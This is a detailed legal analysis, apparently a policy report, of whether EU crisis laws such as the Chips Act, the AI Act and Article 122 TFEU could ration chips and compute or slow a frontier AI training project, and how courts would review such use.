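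The wording of Article 26(4) leaves some doubt about how much disruption the server maker would have to prove. It refers to "undertakings supplying critical sectors whose activities are disrupted or at risk of disruption", and "whose activities" could mean those of the server maker or those of the critical sector. The first reading would help the server maker, because a shortage of power chips disrupts its production. But Article 24(2) limits orders to critical sectors whose operation the crisis disturbs or threatens, so a late delivery to one customer would not be enough under either reading.

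The server maker would also get priority more easily for replacing failed servers that hospitals rely on than for building a larger cluster to train the next frontier model. The developer could not show that the shortage threatens hospital services now just by saying that hospitals will eventually use the model.

In either case, the server maker would have to show that it could not solve the problem another way. When assessing the request, the Commission could reasonably ask whether the data centre had moved essential services onto some of its 100,000 installed accelerators, but this would not give the Commission power over those accelerators.

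Even a successful request would get the project only chips made by plants that the Commission could require to take priority orders. At present, these could include power chips and simple controllers but not leading accelerators. But if 50,000 accelerators sat unused for lack of a few million power chips, an order for around 150 wafers of those chips could help bring all of them into use.

The proposed new law would not settle whether data-centre operators qualify. Annex V would keep the same 13 critical sectors, while Annex VI would list "Datacentres, cloud and AI" among the industrial sectors that use semiconductors. An operator could cite Annex VI as evidence that the Commission sees data centres as users of chips, but the listing would not make AI a critical sector. It also would not show that the Commission wants to keep data centres out of the critical sectors, since space, defence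 and health care appear in both annexes.

### Could the Commission leave out AI?

If digital infrastructure still had enough chips, Article 24(2) would require the Commission to leave out the whole sector, so AI data centres could not benefit as part of it.

The harder case is a shortage that threatens telephone networks but not AI training. Article 24(2) mentions only whole sectors, but according to recital 63, the Commission may limit its measures to "certain parts of them". The article also restricts orders to what is necessary to address serious disruptions. Together, these give the Commission a strong basis for helping telephone networks and refusing priority for new training clusters.

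A ban on priority orders for anything that uses AI would be harder to justify. If a hospital relied on an AI system to analyse emergency scans, the supplier of that system could have as strong a claim as a maker of ordinary medical equipment. The Commission would do better to ask which services would stop without the chips. It would then not need to define AI, and could still refuse a request for chips to train a frontier model.

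The Commission would have less control after delivery. Its order can specify the product and quantity, but Article 26 has no rule on how the beneficiary must use the chips. A cloud company could get accelerators for a hospital service and rent them to an AI developer at night. The Commission could reduce this risk by approving only as many as the hospital service needed, and the missing rules on priority orders could require beneficiaries to report how they used the chips.

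## Could common purchasing or export limits leave an AI project short of chips?

Common purchasing would leave the example developer noticeably short of accelerators only if European governments spent tens of billions of euros and sellers chose to serve them first. Export limits cannot apply to the 50,000 accelerators on order, because those come into the EU from Taiwan. The limits could still affect the developer indirectly, by preventing European parts and machines from reaching the companies that make its chips and servers.

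### How common purchasing works

Suppose the Council has activated the crisis stage, and public hospitals in Spain and Poland are waiting for scanners whose makers cannot get processors. Article 27 of the European Union's Chips Act lets the Commission buy the processors for them through a five-step process.

1. Spain and Poland send the Commission a request with their reasons. At least two member states must ask, and they may use the purchase only to address the supply disruptions that led to the crisis.
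2. The Commission assesses whether the purchase is useful, necessary and proportionate, taking into account the views of the European Semiconductor Board. It can refuse, but must explain why.
3. The Commission drafts an agreement, which Spain, Poland and any other member states that want to take part then sign. The agreement covers liabilities and gives the Commission its mandate. According to recital 72, it may also cover prices, quantities, delivery times and the right to opt out.
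4. The Commission runs the procurement under the EU's Financial Regulation, as it does for its own purchases, and signs the contracts on the governments' behalf. The governments can appoint representatives to help prepare the procurement.
5. Spain and Poland decide how to use the processors, or whether to resell them, within the terms of the agreement.

Under Article 27, the Commission can buy chips, intermediate products and materials, but not finished scanners or servers. Governments could therefore need to resell the chips to manufacturers. If Spain wanted processors for hospital scanners, for example, it would have to pass them on to a scanner maker, because a hospital can't use a loose processor. Governments that bought accelerators would similarly need a server maker to install them.

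Article 27 doesn't require anyone to sell. A chip company can turn the Commission down, ask for a higher price or offer a later delivery date. Private buyers can bid against the Commission, and so can Spain and Poland, because taking part in a common purchase doesn't stop them from buying separately. A company that broke its contract with the example developer to supply the Commission would still owe damages, because the exemption for priority-rated orders doesn't apply to common purchases.

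The Act sets aside no money for common purchasing, so governments would have to pay or find money in the EU budget. It also does not specify what happens to a signed contract if the crisis stage ends before the chips arrive, so a careful seller would want the contract to cover this.

### Paying for a priority right

Article 27(4) gives the Commission a stronger option, which is to finance the production or development of crisis-relevant products "in exchange for a priority right to the result". Because the right comes from a contract, the Commission could obtain it from companies it cannot give orders to, such as a foundry in Taiwan or a memory maker in South Korea.

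If the Commission paid a Taiwanese packaging company to add a production line and received first claim on that line's output, it would probably not hurt the example developer, whose accelerators could still be packaged on the old lines. The new line might also take longer to build than the 12 months of the crisis stage.

Paying in advance for existing capacity would work faster, but it would take more from private customers, who could not use the slots the Commission bought. The packaging company would also have to be willing to make the deal, and it has reason to favor its regular customers, since they will still be buying in five years and the Commission may never buy again.

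### What €1 billion or €10 billion would buy

Suppose an accelerator costs €40,000 and companies sell 10 million of them worldwide each year, for total sales of €400 billion. That total is a plausible order of magnitude, since the European Commission expects worldwide sales of all chips to exceed $1 trillion in 2026. Now suppose a severe shortage cuts supply by 80% and triples the price.

| | Price | World supply per year | €1 billion buys | €10 billion buys |
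|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | €40,000 | 10 million | 25,000 (0.25% of supply) | 250,000 (2.5%) |
| Severe shortage | €120,000 | 2 million | About 8,300 (0.4%) | About 83,000 (4.2%) |

The budget's share of world supply is the budget divided by total sales. If total sales in a normal year were only €200 billion, the shares in the first row would double.

In the shortage, €10 billion buys only a third as many accelerators as it would otherwise, but they make up a larger share of world supply. If every other buyer gave up the same proportion of its accelerators, the example developer would lose about 2,100 of its 50,000. It might lose none, because it has already signed a contract and the Commission would mostly be competing for unreserved chips. A developer placing its next order would be more likely to fall short.

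Fast delivery would have a greater effect. If the Commission wanted 250,000 accelerators within one month of a normal year, it would need about 30% of that month's world output. Few sellers would disappoint so many regular customers at once without a much higher price.

The Commission would also struggle to justify such a purchase. The governments must be buying for critical sectors that the crisis disrupts or threatens, and hospitals analysing scans, for example, would need far fewer than 250,000 accelerators, which is five times the developer's order. A government could argue that digital infrastructure is a critical sector and try to buy them for a public AI data centre, but it would have to show that essential services needed that many. If it succeeded, common purchasing would move accelerators from one large AI project to another.

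### The vaccine purchases

The joint purchase of COVID-19 vaccines shows that the EU can spend enough to change a market. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), the Commission signed 11 contracts with eight manufacturers between August 2020 and November 2021. The contracts covered up to 4.6 billion doses at an expected cost of about €71 billion. At €40,000 each, the same money would buy almost 1.8 million accelerators, or 18% of the illustrative world supply in a normal year.

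By the end of 2021, the Commission had paid manufacturers over €2.55 billion in advance, which helped them develop vaccines and prepare factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Governments also took on some of the financial risk of claims for side effects. By then, manufacturers had delivered nearly 952 million doses to the member states, and 80% of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated.

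Some of this would carry over to chips. As with vaccines, a few companies dominate accelerators and high-bandwidth memory, so the Commission could negotiate with all the important sellers. The procurement rules would also allow serious negotiation. The vaccine purchases followed the same Financial Regulation, and the Court of Auditors found that the most important bargaining took place before the formal invitation to tender.

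The Commission would have much less bargaining power than it had with vaccine manufacturers, though. Those manufacturers needed money for products that might fail, and governments were their main customers. An accelerator designer in a shortage has a proven product and more private customers than it can supply, so an advance payment is worth less to it.

Even the vaccine contracts did not guarantee delivery. Two manufacturers fell well short in the first half of 2021, and the Court of Auditors found that most contracts had no specific provisions for supply disruptions. The Commission could sue a manufacturer, and did so once, but otherwise had limited leverage. According to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors satisfied with Covid vaccine procurement procedures*, the advance purchase contracts did not explicitly guarantee the member states priority access, although they did include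 a promise that the manufacturer had made no conflicting agreements.

An explicit priority right under Article 27(4) would give the Commission a stronger legal claim. But the Commission still could not get chips that the seller had failed to make, and a court might not rule until the crisis was over.

Article 43 of the European Commission's 2026 proposal would keep common purchasing almost unchanged. The main difference is a reference to the newer version of the Financial Regulation.

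### Limiting exports

The Commission turned to export controls when vaccine deliveries fell short, and it could do the same with chips. During a crisis stage, Article 24(3)(b) of the Chips Act allows the European Semiconductor Board to assess how "protective measures" would affect Europe's chip sector and give the Commission an opinion. The Commission would adopt those measures under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/479* (2015), a general law on exports that it can use without a crisis stage, a Council vote or the Board's advice.

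Under Article 5 of the 2015 regulation, the Commission can require companies to obtain authorisation before exporting a product. The Commission can do so only to prevent or remedy a critical situation caused by a shortage of essential products, and only when the EU's interests call for immediate action. If a member state asks for a measure, the Commission has five working days to decide. In urgent cases, it can act first and consult a committee of member-state officials afterwards.

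The measure lapses after six weeks unless the Commission first consults the committee and then adopts a longer one under Article 6. Neither kind of measure affects goods already on their way to the EU's border. If the Commission limits quantities, it must also take into account certain export contracts that companies signed earlier.

This test is easier to meet than the one for a crisis stage, because the shortage does not have to harm a critical sector. The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 might have met it. But the EU has no significant memory production, so there would have been little memory to keep in Europe.

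### The vaccine export controls

On 29 January 2021, the Commission used Article 5 to control vaccine exports. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111*, a manufacturer needed authorisation to export from the member state where it made the vaccine. The national authority could approve an export only if the volume did not threaten deliveries under the EU's own purchase contracts. The authority normally had two working days to draft a decision. If the Commission disagreed with the draft, it had one more working day to give an opinion, which the authority had to follow.

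The rules exempted Switzerland, Norway, Ukraine and many poorer countries, among other destinations. Manufacturers also had to report their exports over the previous three months, so the Commission learned where the doses had gone.

According to a later EU regulation, the Commission moved the vaccine export controls to Article 6 on 12 March. On 24 March it tightened them by requiring authorities to also consider whether an export threatened the EU's overall vaccine supply. It also suspended the exemption for some countries.

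Authorities refused only one vaccine export request. By 12 October 2021, they had approved more than 2,700, covering 832 million doses, according to *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world* (2021), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Brussels Times' *EU continues to export vaccines, no new refusals* reports that Italy blocked 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. That was about one dose for every 3,300 approved. The controls ended on 31 December 2021, and a monitoring system replaced them, according to the EEAS's *EU replaces COVID-19 vaccines export authorisation mechanism with new monitoring tool* (2021).

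The number of refusals probably understates the effect, since a manufacturer that expected a refusal might not have applied. Even so, the Commission used the controls mainly to monitor exports and press manufacturers that were behind on deliveries.

Export controls could strengthen common purchasing of chips in the same way. If a plant in Germany had to deliver power chips to the Commission, national authorities could refuse to let it export such chips until it had done so. The controls could cover every exporter in the EU, whether or not its plant had to accept priority-rated orders.

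### What an export limit could hold back

If an export limit delayed the example project, it would most likely do so by holding up power chips. A server maker in Asia that buys power chips from Germany might be unable to finish the project's servers, even though they are meant for a data centre in the EU. National authorities could avoid this by approving the export. The same problem would arise with any European chips that go to Asia for packaging and then come back, as Nexperia's do. An export limit might make power chips easier to get for a server maker in the EU.

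The 2015 regulation applies to all industrial products, so it could cover lithography machines, which the Commission almost certainly cannot obtain through a priority-rated order. But the shortage test would be hard to meet for the most advanced machines, because Europe has few plants that could use them and is therefore unlikely to run short.

The Commission could argue that chips are the essential product in short supply and that it may restrict exports of machines to remedy the shortage. Article 5 refers to the export of "a product" and does not expressly require that product to be the scarce one. The vaccine export controls also covered active substances and the cell banks used to make vaccines.

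However, those ingredients could help produce vaccines in Europe. A lithography machine held in a Dutch warehouse would produce no chips, and keeping it from a foundry in Taiwan could prolong the shortage without stopping the developer's current order. Taiwan might also respond with its own limits, which would hurt the EU much more.

A government that wanted to keep machines from a foreign AI project for security reasons would do better to use national law. Article 10 of the 2015 regulation leaves member states free to restrict exports on grounds of public security, even without a shortage.

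Export limits would not affect the developer's 100,000 installed accelerators as long as they stayed in the EU. If the developer tried to move them to a data centre abroad, the Commission could in principle require authorisation, but if the Commission refused, the developer could keep running them where they were. It could also keep renting computing time to foreign customers, because the regulation covers products, not services.

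### Stockpiling rules for data centres

Article 32 of the 2026 proposal would let the Commission impose precautions on sectors it had declared "risk-prone" before any crisis. If a sector did not adequately follow its recommendations, the Commission could, after consulting the Board, require companies to assess their risks, keep stocks, diversify their supplies or buy from a second source. It could also set requirements for how they procure chips.

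Data centres are an obvious candidate, because recital 79 names them among the sectors where chips account for much of the value of the final product. The European Commission's annexes to the proposal group data centres with cloud services and AI. The measures might therefore apply to an AI developer as well as to the operator of its data centre, though the Commission would have to specify which companies it meant.

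Whether this would protect the example project depends mostly on what it had to stockpile. If it had to keep spare accelerators equal to 10% of the 100,000 installed, the 10,000 spares would cost €400 million. If accelerators became outdated after four years, the stock would lose about €100 million in value each year. The spares would bring little benefit in a shortage, because the installed accelerators would keep running anyway.

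Cheap parts would be much better to stockpile than accelerators. The 50,000 accelerators on order might need 3 million power chips, which would cost €3 million at €1 each. A server maker with that stock could finish the servers even if a priority-rated order or an export limit interrupted its supply of power chips. Article 32 would let the Commission specify which chips a measure covered, so it could require a stock of power chips but not of accelerators.

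If the Commission introduced a stockpiling rule when chips were already scarce, operators would all order extra at once and make the shortage worse.

A second source of accelerators might not protect the developer from a shortage, because both chip designers might use the same foundry in Taiwan. If a blockade closed the ports the foundry relies on, neither could deliver. The developer would also have to adapt its software to the second designer's chips. The Commission's guidance would have to address buying from at least one "domestic undertaking", but that term can include US-owned companies, so buying from two American designers that use the same Taiwanese foundry might satisfy the guidance.

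Following the rules could help a company in a later crisis, because it must show that it took precautions before it can benefit from a priority-rated order. A server maker that had built up the required stock would have good evidence of this, while one that had ignored the requirement would find it hard to argue that it deserved to go ahead of other customers.

The Commission might try to use the procurement requirements to limit how many accelerators an AI company could buy and so leave more for others. The wording is broad enough to make this argument possible, but it is not convincing. Article 32 concerns precautions that a sector takes to secure its own supply, such as diversification and strategic stocks (recital 81), whereas a purchase limit would make the AI company's supply less secure.

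## Can any EU emergency power reach a data centre that is already running?

The Chips Act gives the Commission no power over accelerators that are already running in a data centre. Among the EU's other laws, the AI Act comes closest, because it lets the Commission take a model off the EU market, but it gives much less control over training. The Council could also adopt a new emergency regulation under the EU treaties, as it did for energy in 2022. It would have a good case if computing power or electricity were scarce, and a weaker one if the only problem were a dangerous model.

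### Where the Chips Act stops

Even during a crisis stage, Article 24 of the EU Chips Act gives the Commission only three tools: information requests, priority-rated orders and common purchasing. The article has no general clause allowing the Commission to take other measures it considers necessary.

The Act gives a government no power to take the example developer's 100,000 installed accelerators, reserve computing time on them, make the operator drop the developer as a customer, or switch the site off.

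Article 26 is about production, and a company that only operates a data centre produces no chips. The article refers to changes in a company's "production sequence", and Article 33 penalises companies that fail to "prioritise the production" of crisis-relevant products. Taking the chips from a data centre comes closest to something the Act allows, because an installed accelerator is still a semiconductor.

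A cloud company that designs its own accelerators and runs them in the EU would be a harder case. If it were under a US priority order, the Commission might treat it as a semiconductor company and require it to serve a hospital supplier first. The Commission could argue that the company must even remove accelerators from its own servers, because Article 26(3) refers to orders for products and does not specify that they must be new. The company would still have the better argument, because dismantling a server is not production.

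Computing time is a service, so the Commission can neither order nor buy it under the Act. A priority-rated order also only names a customer to serve first and doesn't require a supplier to turn anyone away. The crisis chapter does not cover a data centre's operation or its electricity.

The Commission could still ask data centres to postpone training runs and lend capacity to hospitals, but developers could refuse. Article 24(3) lets the European Semiconductor Board advise on "appropriate and effective emergency measures", which need not be limited to the three tools, so the Board could suggest such a request.

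A 12-month crisis stage would shrink the cluster only slightly. If 5% of the accelerators failed in that time and the developer could not replace any, 95,000 would remain. A training run that takes 100 days on the full cluster would then take about 105.

### The EU's share of the world's AI compute

Even a power over every data centre in the EU would cover only a small part of the world's AI compute. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues used public information on about 500 AI supercomputers to add up computing performance by country. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%, leaving roughly 10% for everyone else. A US Federal Reserve note from October 2025, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, put the EU's share at about 5%.

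That figure is a rough guide, because Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, partly because companies do not disclose all their clusters, and companies have built a lot since. But a small share is consistent with the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which says that a lack of data-centre capacity forces European companies to send critical work through foreign cloud providers' infrastructure.

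The memorandum also reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. A company with data centres on several continents can move work between them. If the example developer had a second cluster in Texas, it could copy the saved state of its training run there and continue. The saved state of a model with a trillion parameters might be 16 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A developer with no other cluster would have to find 100,000 accelerators to rent, which would be much harder.

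### The general emergency law

The EU's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) is a general crisis law that has applied since 29 May 2026. Parliament and the Council adopted it after the COVID-19 pandemic, during which member states restricted trade and travel within the EU without coordinating.

The Council can activate an "emergency mode" for up to six months at a time, on a proposal from the Commission. This requires a sudden and exceptional event that severely disrupts the free movement of goods, services or people. A severe supply-chain disruption can also qualify if member states have responded with conflicting measures or are likely to.

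Unlike the test in the Chips Act, this one does not require a chip shortage. Recital 7 mentions large-scale cyberattacks, so if attackers used an AI system to shut down ports and payment networks across Europe, the Council might be able to activate the emergency mode. A training run that had not yet disrupted anything would not qualify. At most, the Council might activate the milder "vigilance mode", which is for a threat that could become an emergency within six months. National authorities would then monitor important supply chains by making voluntary requests for information.

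Article 2 excludes semiconductors, as defined in the Chips Act, and electricity. The Commission therefore could not use this law to obtain accelerators that are not installed in servers or to cut a data centre's power supply. Finished servers are probably not excluded, since they are not themselves semiconductors.

The law has its own version of priority-rated orders, called priority-rated requests, but a company can refuse them, and Article 29 requires the Commission to tell it so. If the company accepts, the request takes precedence over its earlier obligations, and the Commission can fine it up to €100,000 for not complying. The price must take into account what the company loses by putting other customers second, which the Chips Act does not expressly require.

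These requests cover only goods, so the Commission could ask a server maker to supply a hospital before the example developer, but could not use a request to reserve computing time. Because the article refers to the "production or supply" of goods, the Commission could in theory ask the developer to hand over servers already in use, though the developer would presumably decline.

Other parts of the law cover services. If the Council listed cloud computing as a "crisis-relevant service", the Commission could ask data-centre operators about shortages and disruptions, which it cannot do under Article 25 of the Chips Act. It would first have to ask for voluntary answers. If these were not enough, it could require an operator to provide the information or explain its refusal within 20 working days, but it could not fine one that ignored the request. Questions about capacity and stocks may cover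 only goods, so the operator could argue that it need not disclose how many accelerators the developer rents.

The Commission could also recommend that member states share computing services with one another, or procure them for two or more member states that asked. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour each, renting 10,000 accelerators for 30 days would cost €14.4 million. Renting could be a quick way to keep hospital systems running, but the data centre's operator would have to agree. If the operator broke its contract with the developer to free up the accelerators, it would owe damages, as with common purchasing under the Chips Act.

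The emergency mode could make it harder for a government to reserve computing power for its own country. Article 21 prohibits member states from banning exports of crisis-relevant goods or services to other EU countries. If cloud computing were on the Council's list, Germany could not bar German data centres from serving French hospitals during the crisis. But the law leaves national security to the member states, so a government could still try to close a dangerous site under its own security laws.

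### The proposed cloud and AI law

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, the same day as its new chips law. The proposal's article-by-article memorandum mentions no power to ration computing capacity, take over a data centre or shut one down in a crisis. The proposal is mainly about building more capacity, which the Commission wants to triple across the EU's data centres in five to seven years, partly by speeding up permits in designated zones.

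Articles 8 and 9 would let the Commission recognise some frontier AI projects as "frontier AI priority projects" and help them get computing time. When member states contributed computing resources to such a project, the EU would add a proportional amount from EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme, if capacity was available. A project would need broad participation from across the EU, so having a data centre in the EU would not be enough for the example developer to qualify.

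This could redirect public computing time towards a chosen AI project, but it would not give the Commission control over private data centres. Under Recital 35, the new allocations would not be allowed to affect ongoing operations on the public machines or the rights of projects that already have computing time.

Two other parts of the proposal could help in a crisis. Member states could share idle public-sector computing capacity through a "EuroCloud Federation", which might keep essential services running without using the developer's accelerators. The Commission would also monitor how much computing capacity the EU has and how much it needs. In a severe shortage, these figures would help it make the case for emergency measures.

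The proposal would also set four levels of protection against foreign control and other risks. Public bodies whose work matters for public order could buy cloud services only at the second level or above. An operator below that level could lose these customers but could still rent its accelerators to an AI developer.

The European Commission expects the new data centres to increase demand for advanced AI chips and hopes this demand will support European chipmaking. In a shortage, more data centres would also mean more buyers competing for the same accelerators.

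### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the only one of these laws that lets the Commission restrict an AI model because of its risks. The Commission can do this without a shortage or a Council vote. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measure from a model's provider, the company that puts it on the market:

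- steps to comply with the provider's legal obligations
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from a highly capable model
- restricting the model's availability on the EU market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion, which is 10,000 times the maximum fine for not answering an information request under the Chips Act.

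If the Commission made the example developer withdraw a model, the developer would have to stop offering it in the EU. But it could keep running the model on the same accelerators for customers in the US or Japan, because the restriction applies to the EU market, not the data centre.

Withdrawal could even speed up the developer's next training run. Suppose the developer uses 40,000 of its accelerators to serve EU customers and 60,000 to train a new model. After the withdrawal, it could use all 100,000 for training. If training speed rose in proportion to the number of accelerators, a run that would have taken 100 days would take 60.

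The Commission has less power over training. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. A developer that trained a model purely for its own research could therefore have a good argument that the AI Act does not apply to it, even if the model was more dangerous than any on the market.

For a model that the developer plans to release in the EU, the Commission should at least learn about the training early. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the "high-impact capabilities" that can create systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. If each of the example developer's accelerators sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, the full cluster would reach the threshold in about 28 hours.

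The Commission might be able to order a pause in training. Its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models count a model's life cycle from the start of its main training run, which supports applying safety obligations before release. If an evaluation had found a serious risk in a model already on the market, the Commission could argue that pausing further training of that model would reduce the risk. A developer training an entirely new model could rely on Article 2(8) and would probably have the better argument.

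### A new regulation under Article 122

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when there are severe difficulties in the supply of certain products, notably energy. The Commission proposes the measures and the Council decides by qualified majority, without a vote in Parliament.

This can be fast. In 2022, after Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe, the Council adopted a regulation on saving gas on 5 August, 16 days after the Commission proposed it. The regulation asked member states to reduce gas use voluntarily by 15% and let the Council make the reduction compulsory. A second regulation, adopted in October, required member states to cut electricity consumption by at least 5% during peak hours. It also capped the market revenues of some electricity producers at €180 per megawatt-hour.

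These are useful precedents for AI compute because the Council limited consumption as well as trying to increase supply. If a blockade of Taiwan stopped new accelerators from reaching Europe and hospitals could not get enough computing time, a new regulation could require data centres to reserve some capacity for essential services. Reserving 10% of the example developer's cluster would leave 90,000 accelerators for training, so a 100-day run would take about 111 days.

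A developer might object that Article 122 mentions "products", while computing time is a service. The objection is fairly weak, because the words "in particular" make product shortages only one example of when the Council can act. The Council would have an even closer precedent in an electricity shortage. If it required AI data centres to stop training for four peak hours a day, a 100-day training run would take 120 days.

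Article 122 would be harder to use against a dangerous training run when chips, computing time and electricity were all plentiful, because the Commission would have to explain why the run was an economic problem. It could argue that the model might cause severe economic damage, for example by helping attackers disable banks, but it would need good evidence of a harm that had not yet happened.

The Council has read Article 122 broadly before. In December 2025, it used the article to prohibit transfers of about €210 billion in Russian central bank assets back to Russia, arguing that returning them could cause serious economic difficulties in the EU. That ban did not depend on a shortage of any product. But the Council's practice does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, and in August 2025 Parliament challenged in court the use of Article 122 for a €150 billion defence loan programme. A developer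 with a lot at stake would probably challenge a ban on training too.

If the Council acted as quickly as it did on gas, it could intervene with most of a four-month training run still to go. The regulation would need to specify which data centres it covered, who could inspect them and what would happen if an operator refused. The developer could still continue the run on accelerators outside the EU unless the Council also found a way to bind the developer there.

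### The five instruments compared

| Instrument | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Does it cover computing services? | Can it stop a use, or only favour one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Act | A chip shortage that seriously harms critical sectors, and a Council vote | Supply-chain companies for information; certain chip producers for orders | No | It can only favour a buyer of chips |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | A sudden crisis that severely disrupts the EU's internal market, and a Council vote | Mainly member states; companies must answer or explain a refusal, and can reject priority requests | Yes for information, recommendations and procurement; no for priority requests | It can only favour a use, and needs the company's agreement |
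| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | No crisis needed | Mainly member states, public buyers and cloud providers seeking recognition | Yes | It can favour chosen projects on public computers, and limit which cloud services public bodies buy |
| AI Act | A breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk; no crisis needed | Providers of general-purpose AI models | No, it covers the models | It can stop a provider from offering a model in the EU, but probably not from training a new one |
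| Article 122 | Severe economic difficulties, and a new Council regulation | Whoever the new regulation names | Probably, if the regulation includes them | It could do either, with a stronger legal case in a shortage |

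## Could the powers lawfully be used to slow AI, and what would have to change in the text?

The Commission and the Council could not lawfully use the crisis powers mainly to slow an AI project, because the powers exist to deal with chip shortages. But they could lawfully respond to a real shortage in a way that also slowed AI, even if some officials welcomed that effect. To let the Chips Act be used to stop dangerous AI projects, Parliament and the Council would have to change what triggers the powers, what they cover, whom they bind and what the Commission can order.

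### Misuse of powers

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU courts can annul an act for lack of competence, serious procedural errors, a breach of EU law or misuse of powers.

A court could annul the crudest attempts to slow AI for lack of competence, without examining the Commission's motives. No article, for instance, gives the Commission the power to order a data-centre operator to switch off the example developer's 100,000 accelerators. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled part of a Commission decision on this ground on 2 December 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Kostenlose Zuteilung von Treibhausgasemissionszertifikaten (2026–2030)* (2026), the Commission had identified chemical plants in Germany that exceeded emissions benchmarks, in a decision that bound the German authority.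 The General Court found no express legal basis for this, and it rejected an implied power because member states could identify the plants themselves.

The Commission misuses its powers when it uses a power it has for the wrong purpose. The leading version of the test comes from *Fedesa*, a 1990 case about an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. According to the case summary on BAILII, a legal database, "objective, relevant and consistent factors" must show that the institution's only or main purpose was either to pursue an end other than the stated one or to evade a procedure that the Treaty specifically prescribes for the situation.

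If the Commission openly issued a priority-rated order to slow AI, the order would be a misuse of powers even though its stated purpose was its real one. Under the definition in *Esedra*, a later case reproduced in the case-law collection Nordic Procurement Enforcement, misuse includes using a power for a purpose other than the one for which the authority received it. The order would also breach the necessity rule in Article 24 of the Chips Act.

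The part of the test about evading a procedure would help the developer less. The developer could argue that the Commission should have used the AI Act, but that Act's procedure comes from a regulation, not the Treaty. Still, if the Commission had turned to the Chips Act after finding that the AI Act could not stop the training run, its discussions of that choice would be good evidence of its real purpose.

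Claimants seldom win on this ground. The plea failed in *Fedesa*. One of the best-known successes, *Giuffrida v Council* (1976), was a staff dispute in which the Council had held a recruitment competition just to appoint a particular official. Institutions rarely leave such clear evidence when they make economic policy.

A developer would probably need several facts to show that an order was meant to slow AI. Suppose a hospital supplier needs 500 wafers and the Commission orders 2,000 from a plant that mainly serves the developer. The supplier asked for help in March, but the Commission acted only in September, a week after an alarming evaluation of the developer's latest model. The Commission also ignored another plant with spare capacity. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but together they might persuade a court, especially if officials wrote more about the model than the hospitals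 in internal emails. A commissioner's speech saying that slower AI would be welcome would not be enough.

The developer would need to present its full case to the lower court. According to a case summary on the legal database Lexploria, the Court of Justice does not reassess the evidence on appeal unless the lower court distorted it. A claimant also cannot raise a new plea on appeal, so a developer that first argued only proportionality could not add misuse of powers later.

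It would be even harder to prove that the Council had activated the crisis stage for an improper purpose. At least 15 governments must vote in favour, and they may have different motives. If three wanted to slow AI and the others wanted to help hospitals, a court would be unlikely to find that slowing AI was the Council's main purpose.

### Necessity, reasons and fundamental rights

A court could often annul an excessive order without deciding why the Commission issued it. Crisis measures must be necessary and proportionate under Article 24(2), so if an order covers 2,000 wafers and the supplier needs only 500, the Commission has to justify the other 1,500 whatever its motives.

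*Fedesa* also sets out a standard proportionality test. A ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective (CVCE, *Judgment of the Court of Justice, The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture*, 1990). If several measures would work, the institution must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. The Commission might therefore have to explain why it did not order from the plant with spare capacity.

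Article 296 of the Treaty also requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. For a priority-rated order, it would have to explain why the beneficiary qualified, why other remedies were not enough and how it chose the quantity. This makes it harder for the Commission to hide its purpose, because a court can compare the explanation with the evidence the Commission had.

Finally, the order would have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, including freedom of contract, and Article 17 protects property. According to recital 71 of the Chips Act, the duty to prioritise production respects both rights. The courts can disagree, but Article 52 of the Charter allows a law to limit either right if it respects the essence of that right and the limit is proportionate.

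The plant would have the stronger Charter claim, because the order directly changes what it must produce and for whom. The developer could argue that the order interferes with its contract, but delaying its 50,000 accelerators by a few weeks would probably not restrict its freedom to do business disproportionately. The developer's property claim would be even weaker, since it does not yet own the undelivered chips and the EU courts do not generally treat expected profits as property.

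### Who could sue, and how quickly

A plant that receives a priority-rated order can challenge it in the General Court, because the Commission addressed the decision to the plant. It has two months to do so, plus a short extension for distance. If it ignores the order and waits for a penalty, it may then be too late to argue that the order itself was unlawful. The court would still have unlimited jurisdiction over the penalty under Article 33(7) of the Chips Act, so it could cancel, reduce or increase it.

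The plant could also argue that the Council should never have activated the crisis stage. Article 277 of the Treaty lets a claimant challenge the general act on which a decision is based. Two companies are doing this in a pending case about the Net-Zero Industry Act. According to the notice on EUR-Lex, they want the court to annul a Commission decision that lists them among those required to make certain contributions, and to declare the underlying rules inapplicable.

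The developer would find it harder to sue because the order is not addressed to it, so it would have to show "direct and individual concern". Direct concern means that the order itself changes the developer's legal position, without leaving the plant a real choice. But Article 26 lets the plant decide which customer has to wait, so the plant's choice might cause the delay to the accelerators, rather than the Commission's order. The developer could reply that Article 26(7) takes away its right to damages for the delay.

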